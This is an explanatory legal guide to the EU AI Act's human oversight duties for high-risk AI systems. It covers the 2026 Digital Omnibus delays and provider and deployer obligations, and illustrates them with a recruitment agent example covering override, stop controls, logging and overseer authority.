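# Human oversight duties under the EU AI Act for high-risk systems already in use, and how to audit a portfolio of AI agents against them

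## The Act's parties, dates and main terms

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers companies, public bodies and other organisations that develop, sell or use AI systems in the EU, and its rules get stricter as the possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights grows. Under its human oversight rules, developers must build high-risk systems that people can understand, monitor, override and stop while they are in use. Organisations that use these systems must assign capable people to oversee them.

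The high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026 for AI systems with certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

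### The risk classes

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe four classes of AI system. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as certain kinds of social scoring and the detection of employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight before the systems reach the market. A system is classed as high-risk either through a regulated product, such as a surgical robot with an AI safety component (Annex I of the Act), or through a listed sensitive use, such as sorting CVs in recruitment (Annex III). Chatbots and deepfakes fall into a transparency class, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with machine-made content. All other systems count as minimal risk.

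When preparing the original proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems fall into that last class. Article 4 of the Act requires all providers and deployers, whatever the risk class, to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, although the Commission describes the last class as free of any requirements. Since July 2026, providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. The classes can overlap. An agent that interviews job applicants by chat may be high-risk because it is used for recruitment and subject to the transparency duties because it uses chat.

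### Providers, deployers and operators

The Act assigns most duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reprints the Act's definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives.

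Suppose a retailer buys an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and books interviews. The software firm that developed the agent and sells it under its own brand is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer. If the software firm is American and a Dutch company first brings the agent onto the EU market under the American firm's name, the Dutch company is the importer. Any other reseller is a distributor.

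If the retailer's own engineers build the same agent, using a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) rented from an AI laboratory, the retailer is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties. It is the provider because it developed the system and put it into service for its own use. Hiring a contractor to write the code would not change this as long as the retailer runs the agent under its own name, since the definition of provider includes anyone who "has an AI system" developed. The laboratory is the provider of the model, for which the Act has separate rules, but not of the agent.

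An organisation can also slip from one role into the other. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text that the Commission published for consultation, warn deployers of three ways in which Article 25(1) can give them a provider's obligations:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
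- They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident with a flexible tool. If the retailer buys a general office assistant for drafting emails and later sets it up to rank job applicants, it may have made itself the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. This depends largely on how the vendor described the product, because a provider defines a system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If those materials already promote the assistant for recruitment, the retailer has not changed the assistant's intended purpose.

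When a deployer takes over the provider's role, the original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system. Under the amended Article 25(2), the vendor must still cooperate with the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that repurposes an agent against the vendor's stated limits could therefore have all of a provider's obligations but no right to the vendor's files. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so the way these rules apply in borderline cases may still change.

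The provider must also judge whether a system is high-risk, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. A deployer that buys an agent can start from the vendor's judgement, but an organisation that builds one in-house must make its own.

The Act assigns roles separately for each system, so one company will often be a deployer for some of its agents and a provider for others. The practical unit to count is therefore the deployment, which the Act does not define and which here means one AI system that one organisation uses for one purpose. A count of software licences would include an office assistant used for two purposes only once.

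### Placing on the market and putting into service

A system comes within the Act's reach when it is placed on the market or put into service. Placing a system on the market means supplying it on the EU market for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, or the provider first using it there itself for that purpose.

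The form of supply makes no difference. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists cloud access and application programming interfaces (APIs, which let one program call another) alongside downloads and physical copies. The Commission's guidance also treats in-house development and deployment as putting into service. The guidance concerns the bans, but the Act defines both terms once for all its provisions, so the same reading should apply to high-risk systems.

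The retailer's vendor placed the bought agent on the market when it first offered that product in the EU, possibly years before the retailer signed a contract. The home-made agent enters service on the day the retailer first uses it for real recruitment. Calling that first use a pilot may not help, because the Act exempts temporary real-world testing from counting as either event only if the testing meets the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. The dates of these events also determine whether a system can benefit from the grace period for older high-risk systems.

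### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a general-purpose model, that plans and takes several steps towards a goal using tools such as a calendar, a customer database or an email account. A plain chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The recruitment agent opens the applications, scores them, writes to the candidates and fills the interview slots. Each step builds on the one before, so whoever oversees the agent has to follow a chain of actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) reports that businesses already deploy such agents at scale, in functions from customer service and recruitment to clinical decision support and the management of critical infrastructure.

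The Act neither defines agents nor puts them in a separate class. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that people use the term inconsistently and finds broad agreement only on a minimum: an agent receives input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. This is looser than the description above, since a program that reads a support ticket and makes a single function call would qualify. The difference hardly matters for compliance, because neither description has legal force. The relevant legal definition is that of an AI system in Article 3(1): a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

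An agent will normally meet that definition. A model alone does not, because it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, but an agent typically has them. A vendor may also sell a fixed script as an "agent", but the Act does not cover software that infers nothing. As the European Commission points out in its draft guidelines, not every automated decision-making system is an AI system. An organisation that searches its records for the word "agent" will therefore find some tools that fall outside the Act and miss others that fall within it.

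The 2026 amendment added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a new Annex XIV. The annex lists codes for the types of AI system an assessment body may check, and the phrase appears there under emerging technologies. The entry creates no duties for those who build or use agents. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and for now the same rules apply to agents as to any other AI system.

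### The dates and why they moved

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. The consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* has a general start date of 2 August 2026 and a series of exceptions to it. With the amendment, the main stages are these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including AI literacy, and the original eight bans in Article 5 |
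| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance and most provisions on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
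| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The lawmakers explained the delay in recitals 2 and 40 of the amendment. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems. The lawmakers thought the added compliance costs of keeping to August 2026 would have outweighed the benefits.

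The Commission had first proposed a more flexible delay, on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, 2026). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes how it would have worked. Once the Commission decided that enough support for compliance existed, the rules would have applied six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for certain systems in Annex I products. Without such a decision, they would have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and Council rejected the conditional start and made those two backstops fixed dates. Organisations can now plan around a fixed date, though the rules will no longer start sooner if standards are ready early. Recital 40 still urges the Commission to have guidance and other support ready in due time.

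Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Some sources give other dates, but the Official Journal text is the one to rely on. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, puts the adoption on 29 May, which conflicts with the Official Journal. The Commission's question page has the right start dates for the high-risk rules but still gives superseded ones in its answer about older systems.

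As of 6 December 2026, the AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An employer whose agent ranks job applicants without human oversight is therefore not in breach of those duties, though other EU laws may already require human review. The original Article 5 bans and the Article 50 transparency duties do apply. The new bans and the marking duty for older generative AI systems have applied since 2 December.

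Just under twelve months remain before the Annex III date, and some official help is still in draft. Deployers of certain Annex III systems will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. The Commission is taking comments on its template for that assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An organisation that waits for every template and standard to be final may have little time to review its own systems.

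Preparing for the oversight duties when agents are already in use means answering three questions: what the duties will require of providers and deployers, whether they apply to systems that were in use before the new dates, and how an organisation can find which of its deployments they cover.

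## What a high-risk system must allow its overseers to do

Article 14 of the Act sets the human oversight requirements for high-risk systems. It mainly binds providers, because it covers how they design a system and what they tell deployers about it. Under Article 26, deployers are responsible for assigning and training the people who oversee the system.

The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows no edits to it. The amendment did change which products the article covers. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery.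 According to recital 42 of the amendment, the Commission will instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Neither change affects the uses in Annex III, so Article 14 still applies in full to a recruitment agent.

### Effective oversight in proportion to the risk

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must work in practice, so a dashboard that recruiters cannot understand or a stop button that takes an hour to respond does not meet the requirement.

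Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of such misuse covers interaction with other AI systems. The vendor of a recruitment agent would have to consider recruiters who approve a week's rejections with one click, and probably also applicants who use AI tools to tailor their CVs to the agent's criteria.

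Under the same paragraph, oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to add controls for those it cannot eliminate. If a provider knows that its agent marks down applicants with foreign diplomas and can fix this, it may not rely on recruiters to catch the fault instead.

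Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The vendor of the recruitment agent might build in a stop button and a holding queue for rejections, and specify that each customer should name a recruiter for every vacancy and review a weekly sample.

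A vendor that leaves all oversight measures to its customers must still meet paragraph 1, which applies to the design, even though paragraph 3 allows "either one or both" types of measure. A line in the manual telling customers to supervise the agent would not be enough if the agent gave them no means of doing so. The draft European standard on human oversight seems consistent with this. Its table of contents, listed in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body, includes clauses on the conditions for leaving measures to deployers and on limits to the remaining risk.

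### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, using the tools and methods available;
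- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Under point (b), the provider must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the Act does not require proof that they resist it. The draft standard may go further, since it has clauses on both awareness of the bias and testing for it. Experiments on human overseers give some idea of how much awareness alone can achieve.

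The phrase "in any particular situation" in point (d) makes it hard to rely on general supervision alone. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal article from In Principle, describes a "human in command" model, in which people control the system as a whole but do not necessarily follow individual processes. In its example, an AI system decides on employees' pay rises, and the overseers only check that the overall results stay within a defined level of parity. Such checks can reveal discrimination that no single case would show. But if the overseers could not change one employee's result, the system would probably fall short of point (d).

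AAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to the article, infers a further, unwritten condition that the overseer must be able to understand and act on the information the system provides. Alerts and explanations are of little use to a recruiter who does not understand them or has no time to respond.

### The two-person check for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

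Suppose a stadium uses cameras to spot banned visitors, and data protection law allows it to. When the system flags a face, the stewards may not turn the visitor away until two qualified people have each checked the match. Under Article 12, the system's logs must identify those two people and record the period of use, the database and the input that produced the match. A door scanner that only confirms an employee's claimed identity performs one-to-one verification, which the Act defines separately from identification.

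The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself because it thinks the check takes too long. The exception removes only the two-person verification, and the other four paragraphs of Article 14 still apply.

The draft standard has clauses on technically preventing the release of unreviewed identifications and on keeping reviewers independent of each other. The independence requirement relates to the word "separately", because a second confirmation may add little if the steward giving it sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match.

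### Whether a human in the loop is mandatory

Whether the Act requires a human in the loop for every high-risk system depends on which of three arrangements Article 14 permits. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output before it takes effect, so a recruiter would confirm each rejection before the agent emails the candidate. With a human on the loop, the agent sends the emails by itself while the recruiter watches and can step in. In after-the-fact review, the recruiter reads some or all of last week's rejections and reopens the mistaken ones.

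Article 14 uses none of these terms, and the wording of its first four paragraphs leaves the arrangement open. Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they do so at every decision. Paragraph 3 ties the oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if every system had to wait for approval. Paragraph 4 treats automation bias as a particular concern for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, which implies that the article also covers systems that do more. The ability to reverse an output also suggests that some outputs will already have taken effect.

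Paragraph 5, by contrast, bars the deployer from acting until people have confirmed the result, and it applies "in addition" to the other measures. If the lawmakers had wanted confirmation for all high-risk systems, they could have put similar words in paragraph 1. Paragraphs 1 to 4 never mention approval, so the text gives little support to the possible reading that paragraph 5 merely adds a second person to an approval step the rest of the article assumes.

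The draft standard supports the same reading, although it cannot determine what the law means. It groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and has a clause on situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Its drafters do not appear to assume that a person approves every output.

After-the-fact review will rarely be enough by itself, though, because overseers must also be able to interrupt the system. A recruiter who checks the agent only on Mondays can do little about a fault that appears on Tuesday.

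The best argument for prior approval rests on the word "effectively". If an agent acts faster than a person can respond, watching it may prevent nothing. If the recruitment agent rejects 200 applicants an hour and the recruiter checks the dashboard every 30 minutes, a faulty criterion could affect about 100 people before anyone notices. If the action is also irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, a person can only usefully intervene beforehand. On this view, Article 14 may in practice require approval for some actions, although it never says so explicitly. The draft standard includes a clause on "reaction timeframe", which seems to respond to the same problem.

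This argument is convincing for some actions, but there are sometimes alternatives to approval. The vendor could hold each rejection email for 24 hours, during which the recruiter can cancel it. It could also cap the number of rejections per hour, or let the agent draft emails but not send them. Approval can also increase the risk. If an AI system dispatches ambulances, waiting for a person to confirm each dispatch could cost lives. A recruiter who must approve 200 rejections an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too short for effective oversight.

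In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the Commission's Futurium forum, one contributor suggests that organisations could use automated supervisors to keep human oversight available and auditable. This is a personal opinion, not the Commission's. The proposal seems compatible with Article 14 as long as people can understand the automated supervisor's findings and act on them. Paragraph 1 requires oversight by "natural persons", so a second AI system that watches the first would not meet the requirement alone.

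The Act therefore does not impose a general requirement for a human in the loop, though it probably does require prior approval for some fast or irreversible actions where no delay, limit or other safeguard would work. No court has tested either point on these duties, which do not yet apply, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) note that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, providers can compare how soon each of an agent's actions becomes irreversible with how quickly an overseer could realistically respond.

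### The five abilities in a recruitment agent

Suppose the retailer's agent also rejects candidates who score below a threshold on the retailer's criteria, changes their status in the applicant database and emails them. The table shows one way the vendor could give the five abilities to the recruiter who oversees the agent.

| Ability | Interface | Permissions | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A page on the agent's tested accuracy and known weak spots, such as scanned CVs; a live rejection rate for each vacancy, with an alert when it jumps | The recruiter can open every application, including rejected ones, and every step the agent took | Time, input and result of each step, including each email and database change |
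| Stay aware of automation bias | In a sample of cases, the recruiter judges the application before seeing the agent's score | The recruiter cannot clear a batch of rejections with one click | Time spent on each review; share of rejections that the recruiter overturns |
| Interpret | The score, an explanation of what it means, and the CV passages relevant to each criterion | The recruiter can see the criteria and the threshold | Versions of the model, instructions and criteria behind each score |
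| Disregard, override or reverse | A "keep this candidate" button beside every rejection; an option to handle a vacancy without the agent | The recruiter needs nobody else's approval, and the agent cannot undo the recruiter's decision | The agent's output, the recruiter's decision and the reason for it |
| Stop | One button for a single vacancy and another for the whole agent | The recruiter can cut off the agent's access to email and the database, and the agent cannot restart itself | What the agent had finished, started and queued when it stopped |

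The Act does not prescribe any of these features. A shop that receives ten applications a month could manage with fewer, since its owner can read them all. Article 12 does require every high-risk system to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. But the Act sets a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification, so the vendor of a recruitment agent has to work out what to record.

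Access to rejected applications is particularly important here. Recruiters normally spend their time on the candidates who get through, so they may never see the good ones the agent rejected. An agent could therefore make serious mistakes for months while its shortlists looked excellent.

A language model's explanation of its own score may be plausible without reflecting how the model arrived at that score. The vendor should therefore also keep the application, the criteria and the model version, so that someone can rerun the case or change one detail and see whether the result changes. Logs of how long recruiters spend on each review are a form of staff monitoring, and the retailer would need to check them against employment and data protection law.

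### What it means to stop an agent

A stop button is harder to picture for an agent that works through email and databases than for a factory machine, because the agent's effects remain after it stops. The Act requires the system to halt in a "safe state" but does not define the term.

Suppose the retailer's agent has 300 rejections to process and the vendor has built in no delay. Partway through, the recruiter notices the problem with foreign diplomas and presses stop. By then the agent has emailed 120 candidates and marked another 20 as rejected in the database without emailing them. Stopping protects the 160 it hasn't reached, but it does nothing for the 120 and leaves the 20 listed as rejected without their knowing.

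A stop should therefore halt the language model, cancel the agent's queued emails and scheduled tasks, stop any other agents it has started, and either finish or undo the step it was working on. The recruiter should then receive a list of what the agent has done. The stop control should work outside the model, for example by withdrawing the agent's passwords and access rights. If the recruiter can only type "stop" into a chat window, stopping the agent depends on the model reading the message and following it.

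Point (d), the ability to reverse an output, covers repairing the damage. The draft standard also lists "reverse" and "safe state transition" as separate functions. How much the recruiter can reverse depends on choices the vendor made before anything went wrong. If the database keeps old values, the recruiter can restore the 140 changed records in a few minutes. The retailer cannot unsend the emails, but it can write to the 120 candidates again and reopen their applications. No software function can undo the harm to a candidate who has meanwhile accepted a worse job elsewhere.

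So a vendor can help the overseer more by delaying an agent's irreversible actions than by making the stop button faster. The vendor also has to consider what happens to the work after the agent stops. If the retailer has nobody to take over, the 160 remaining applicants could wait for weeks.

### How a provider shows compliance

The provider must show through a conformity assessment that a high-risk system meets the requirements, including those of Article 14. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this assessment itself. According to recital 43 of the amendment, the designation codes for outside assessment bodies currently cover only biometric systems among the Annex III uses, so the vendor of a recruitment agent would assess its own product. For AI in regulated products, the procedure follows the relevant product law, and according to recital 20, an outside assessment is not automatic.

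Self-assessment still has to produce evidence. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it reaches the market, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. To test oversight, the vendor could plant errors in a set of applications and measure how many the recruiters find, how long they take to stop the agent, and how many emails it sends before they do. The Act does not require this particular test, but the results would be much stronger evidence of effective oversight than a screenshot showing that a stop button exists.

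Article 11 requires the provider to demonstrate compliance in technical documentation, which it must prepare before the system goes on the market and keep up to date. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide. The authorities can use the documentation to check the provider's conclusions.

Deployers will mostly see the instructions for use under Article 13. These must describe the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help people interpret the output. They must also cover:

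- the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances of use or misuse that may create risks;
- changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment;
- how to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant.

The retailer can therefore ask its vendor to describe specific oversight measures. A sentence such as "customers should ensure appropriate human oversight" would not satisfy Article 13, because it does not describe a measure. If the retailer builds the agent itself, its developers must produce the same information for the recruitment team.

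### Where the standards and guidelines stand

Harmonised standards are meant to make this easier. Providers do not have to follow them, but a system that conforms to them is presumed under the Act to meet the corresponding requirements. The presumption applies only once the standard has been cited in the Official Journal and, as the European Commission noted in its request to the standards bodies, only to the requirements the standard covers.

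The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament reported that one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, was out and that the rest were still in development. The date is uncertain, because Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, had already listed that standard, EN 18286, as published in July. The Parliament may have been referring to its citation in the Official Journal. A standard on how a provider organises its quality management does not show that a recruiter can oversee a particular agent.

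The draft standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI, it provides terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN published the draft in Germany on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Separate drafts cover logging and transparency, so a provider may need all three to support the oversight features of one agent.

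The remaining steps could be fairly quick. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote on AI standards if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. If the oversight draft takes this route, they will leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version, so providers would have a standard sooner, but perhaps one with known weaknesses.

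The draft international standard ISO/IEC 42105 also gives guidance on human oversight. The enquiry listed in DIN's *Information technology* (2025) ran until 16 February 2026, and the Luxembourg data sheet still showed the text as under development in July. The draft may help with design work, but following it would not create a presumption of compliance with the Act unless it became a harmonised European standard.

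As of 6 December 2026, the Commission also does not appear to have published guidelines on the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported on its plans for new guidance in early December 2025, and Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, lists compliance with the high-risk requirements among the subjects for 2026. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to issue separate guidelines for AI in regulated products, but these may not help the provider of a recruitment agent.

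For now, a provider designing oversight features has to work from the text of Article 14, using the draft standard as a guide to what the final one may contain. Following the draft gives no presumption of compliance, so the provider should record why it chose each measure and how it tested that measure.

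## What organisations that use a high-risk system must do

Article 26 of the Act sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment delayed the start of Article 26 and the other high-risk rules but did not change the article's text, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. A deployer outside the EU has the same duties if it uses the system's output in the EU, as a British retailer would if it used the system to rank applicants for its shops in Dublin.

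### Using and monitoring the system

Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions for use. For example, if the instructions limit the recruitment agent to shop-floor jobs, the retailer could disable it for head-office vacancies and tell recruiters about the limit.

Deployers must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The retailer controls the criteria and any example applications it gives the agent, but not what applicants write in their CVs. If all its examples of good candidates come from one city-centre shop, the agent may be bad at ranking applicants for rural shops.

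Deployers must also monitor the system according to the instructions. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. These duties apply even without proof that anyone has been harmed. Article 26 does not say when a deployer may start using the system again, so the retailer needs enough recruiters to handle applications by hand in the meantime.

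Under a separate rule, the deployer must immediately report a serious incident to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage, and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the retailer discovered that its agent had been rejecting people because of their ethnic origin, it would probably have to report this as a serious incident.

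Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the vendor keeps the logs on its own servers, the deployer should secure access to them in the contract, because it will need the logs to monitor the system and answer complaints.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that it will be used. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is being used. When an agent handles job applications, the second rule covers external applicants, and both rules probably cover employees who apply for a promotion. Article 2(11) lets member states protect workers better than the Act does, so national law or a collective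 agreement may require more.

Some deployers have special rules:

- Public authorities may not use a high-risk system if they find that nobody has registered it in the EU database as required.
- Financial institutions that comply with EU rules on their internal governance count as meeting the monitoring duty, but they must still appoint overseers.
- Police forces that use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect must request authorisation from a court or similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. There is an exception for the initial identification of a potential suspect.

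### Appointing overseers

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these terms. The European Commission announced in its draft classification guidelines that later guidelines would cover the obligations of providers and deployers.

For the recruitment agent, competence would include knowing what the job requires and how to recognise unlawful discrimination. Training would cover how the agent works, including its weaknesses, what its scores mean and how to stop it. Support would include enough time for each review, a colleague who can take over and a contact at the vendor who answers questions. The overseers need not be employees, since the article refers only to "natural persons", but a contractor would need the same power over the system as an employee.

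Authority may be the hardest of the four to provide, because it depends on how the rest of the organisation treats the overseer's decisions. The overseer needs at least the formal power to use the controls that Article 14 requires, such as overriding a result or stopping the system. But an overseer whose job description grants that power may still not use it if doing so would mean missing their targets.

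Suppose a recruiter works seven and a half hours a day and has a daily target of 200 reviewed rejections. Confirming a rejection takes two minutes. Overturning one takes 15, because the recruiter has to write a justification and call the shop manager. Confirming all 200 would take 400 minutes, leaving 50 to spare. Each overturned rejection adds 13 minutes, so the recruiter can overturn three a day and still meet the target. If the agent wrongly rejects ten good candidates a day, the recruiter must either miss the target or let seven mistakes stand.

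This recruiter has permission to overrule the agent but arguably lacks the authority to do so. The retailer could reply that "authority" means only formal power and that employers are free to set targets. Even if that is right, the retailer would struggle to show that it gave the recruiter the necessary support.

The retailer could solve much of the problem by allowing more time for overturned cases and dropping the call to the shop manager. It should also let the recruiter stop the agent without asking the managers whose vacancies would be delayed. It can still ask for reasons and check the quality of the recruiter's decisions. If managers press an overseer to approve results regardless, the overseer can report this under the EU's whistleblower directive, which Article 87 extends to infringements of the Act.

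### Where the provider's duty ends

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog article, explains that deployers' obligations concern the risks of using a system in practice. The boundary between the provider's and deployer's duties is less obvious when the provider only specifies an oversight measure for the deployer to carry out, instead of building one into the product.

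Suppose the vendor's instructions require a trained recruiter to review a weekly sample of rejected applications. Article 14 requires the vendor to make those applications accessible, explain the scores and give the recruiter a way to reverse a rejection. The retailer must choose the recruiter, set aside the hours, make sure the reviews happen and act on the findings. If the recruiter never opens the sample, the retailer has breached Article 26.

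Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. The retailer can decide whether one recruiter reviews the whole sample or five share it, but it cannot drop the review for taking too long. If the review proves unworkable, the retailer can ask the vendor to change the instructions, use the agent for fewer vacancies or stop using it.

Vague instructions are harder to follow. If the vendor does not specify a sample size, the retailer has to choose one. Reviewing two applications a week might satisfy the wording, but the retailer would learn very little about an agent that rejects thousands. The retailer should ask the vendor for a figure and the reasoning behind it.

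Organisations must appoint overseers even when the provider has built every oversight measure into the product, because Article 26(2) makes no exception for such systems.

### When the product lacks the controls

A deployer cannot oversee a system properly if the product offers no way to override or stop it. Before buying the agent, the retailer can test these controls with invented applications and make the controls a condition of the contract. It has to negotiate this itself, because Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between a provider and the suppliers of its models and components, but not between a provider and its customers.

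After the purchase, the retailer can often limit what the agent does. It could withdraw the agent's access to email, so that a recruiter has to send each rejection, or use the agent only for vacancies with few applicants. Removing permissions is probably legally safer than rewriting the agent, because rewriting it could make the retailer its provider. The retailer should still ask the vendor whether the restricted set-up complies with the instructions.

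If these limits are not enough, the retailer should stop using the agent. If the missing control means the agent may present a risk, the retailer must suspend it and report the problem to the vendor or distributor and to the authority.

The retailer can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, which gives this right to any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement. If the authority evaluates a risky system and finds that it breaches the Act, it must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system, generally within no more than 15 working days. The retailer could therefore lose the agent at short notice, which is another reason to keep a manual process ready.

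### AI literacy and overseer training

Until July 2026, the AI literacy duty in Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among staff who deal with AI. They now only have to support the development of that literacy. The European Parliament and Council explained in recital 8 of the amendment that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

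Article 26(2) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the competence and training they need. The amendment did not weaken this requirement, which is stricter than Article 4's requirement to make an effort.

The retailer might meet Article 4 for its office staff with a short course on how language models make mistakes. That course would not teach a recruiter how to interpret this agent's scores or stop the agent. If a recruiter fails a test on those points, Article 26(2) would require the retailer to train the recruiter further or appoint someone else, whereas Article 4 does not require it to bring that person up to any given level.

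### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except when they use systems for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The retailer would not need an assessment for its recruitment agent, but a city council using the same agent would.

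The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how it will implement the human oversight measures in the instructions for use;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its complaint mechanisms.

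The oversight entry requires a description of the measures, but no evidence that they work. A council could arguably complete it by writing that "trained staff review all rejections". The entry would be more useful if the council also stated who reviews the cases, how many each person handles, whether they can overrule the agent and what happens if they stop it. If the council works out the caseload before launch, it may find that two officers cannot review 3,000 rejections a month.

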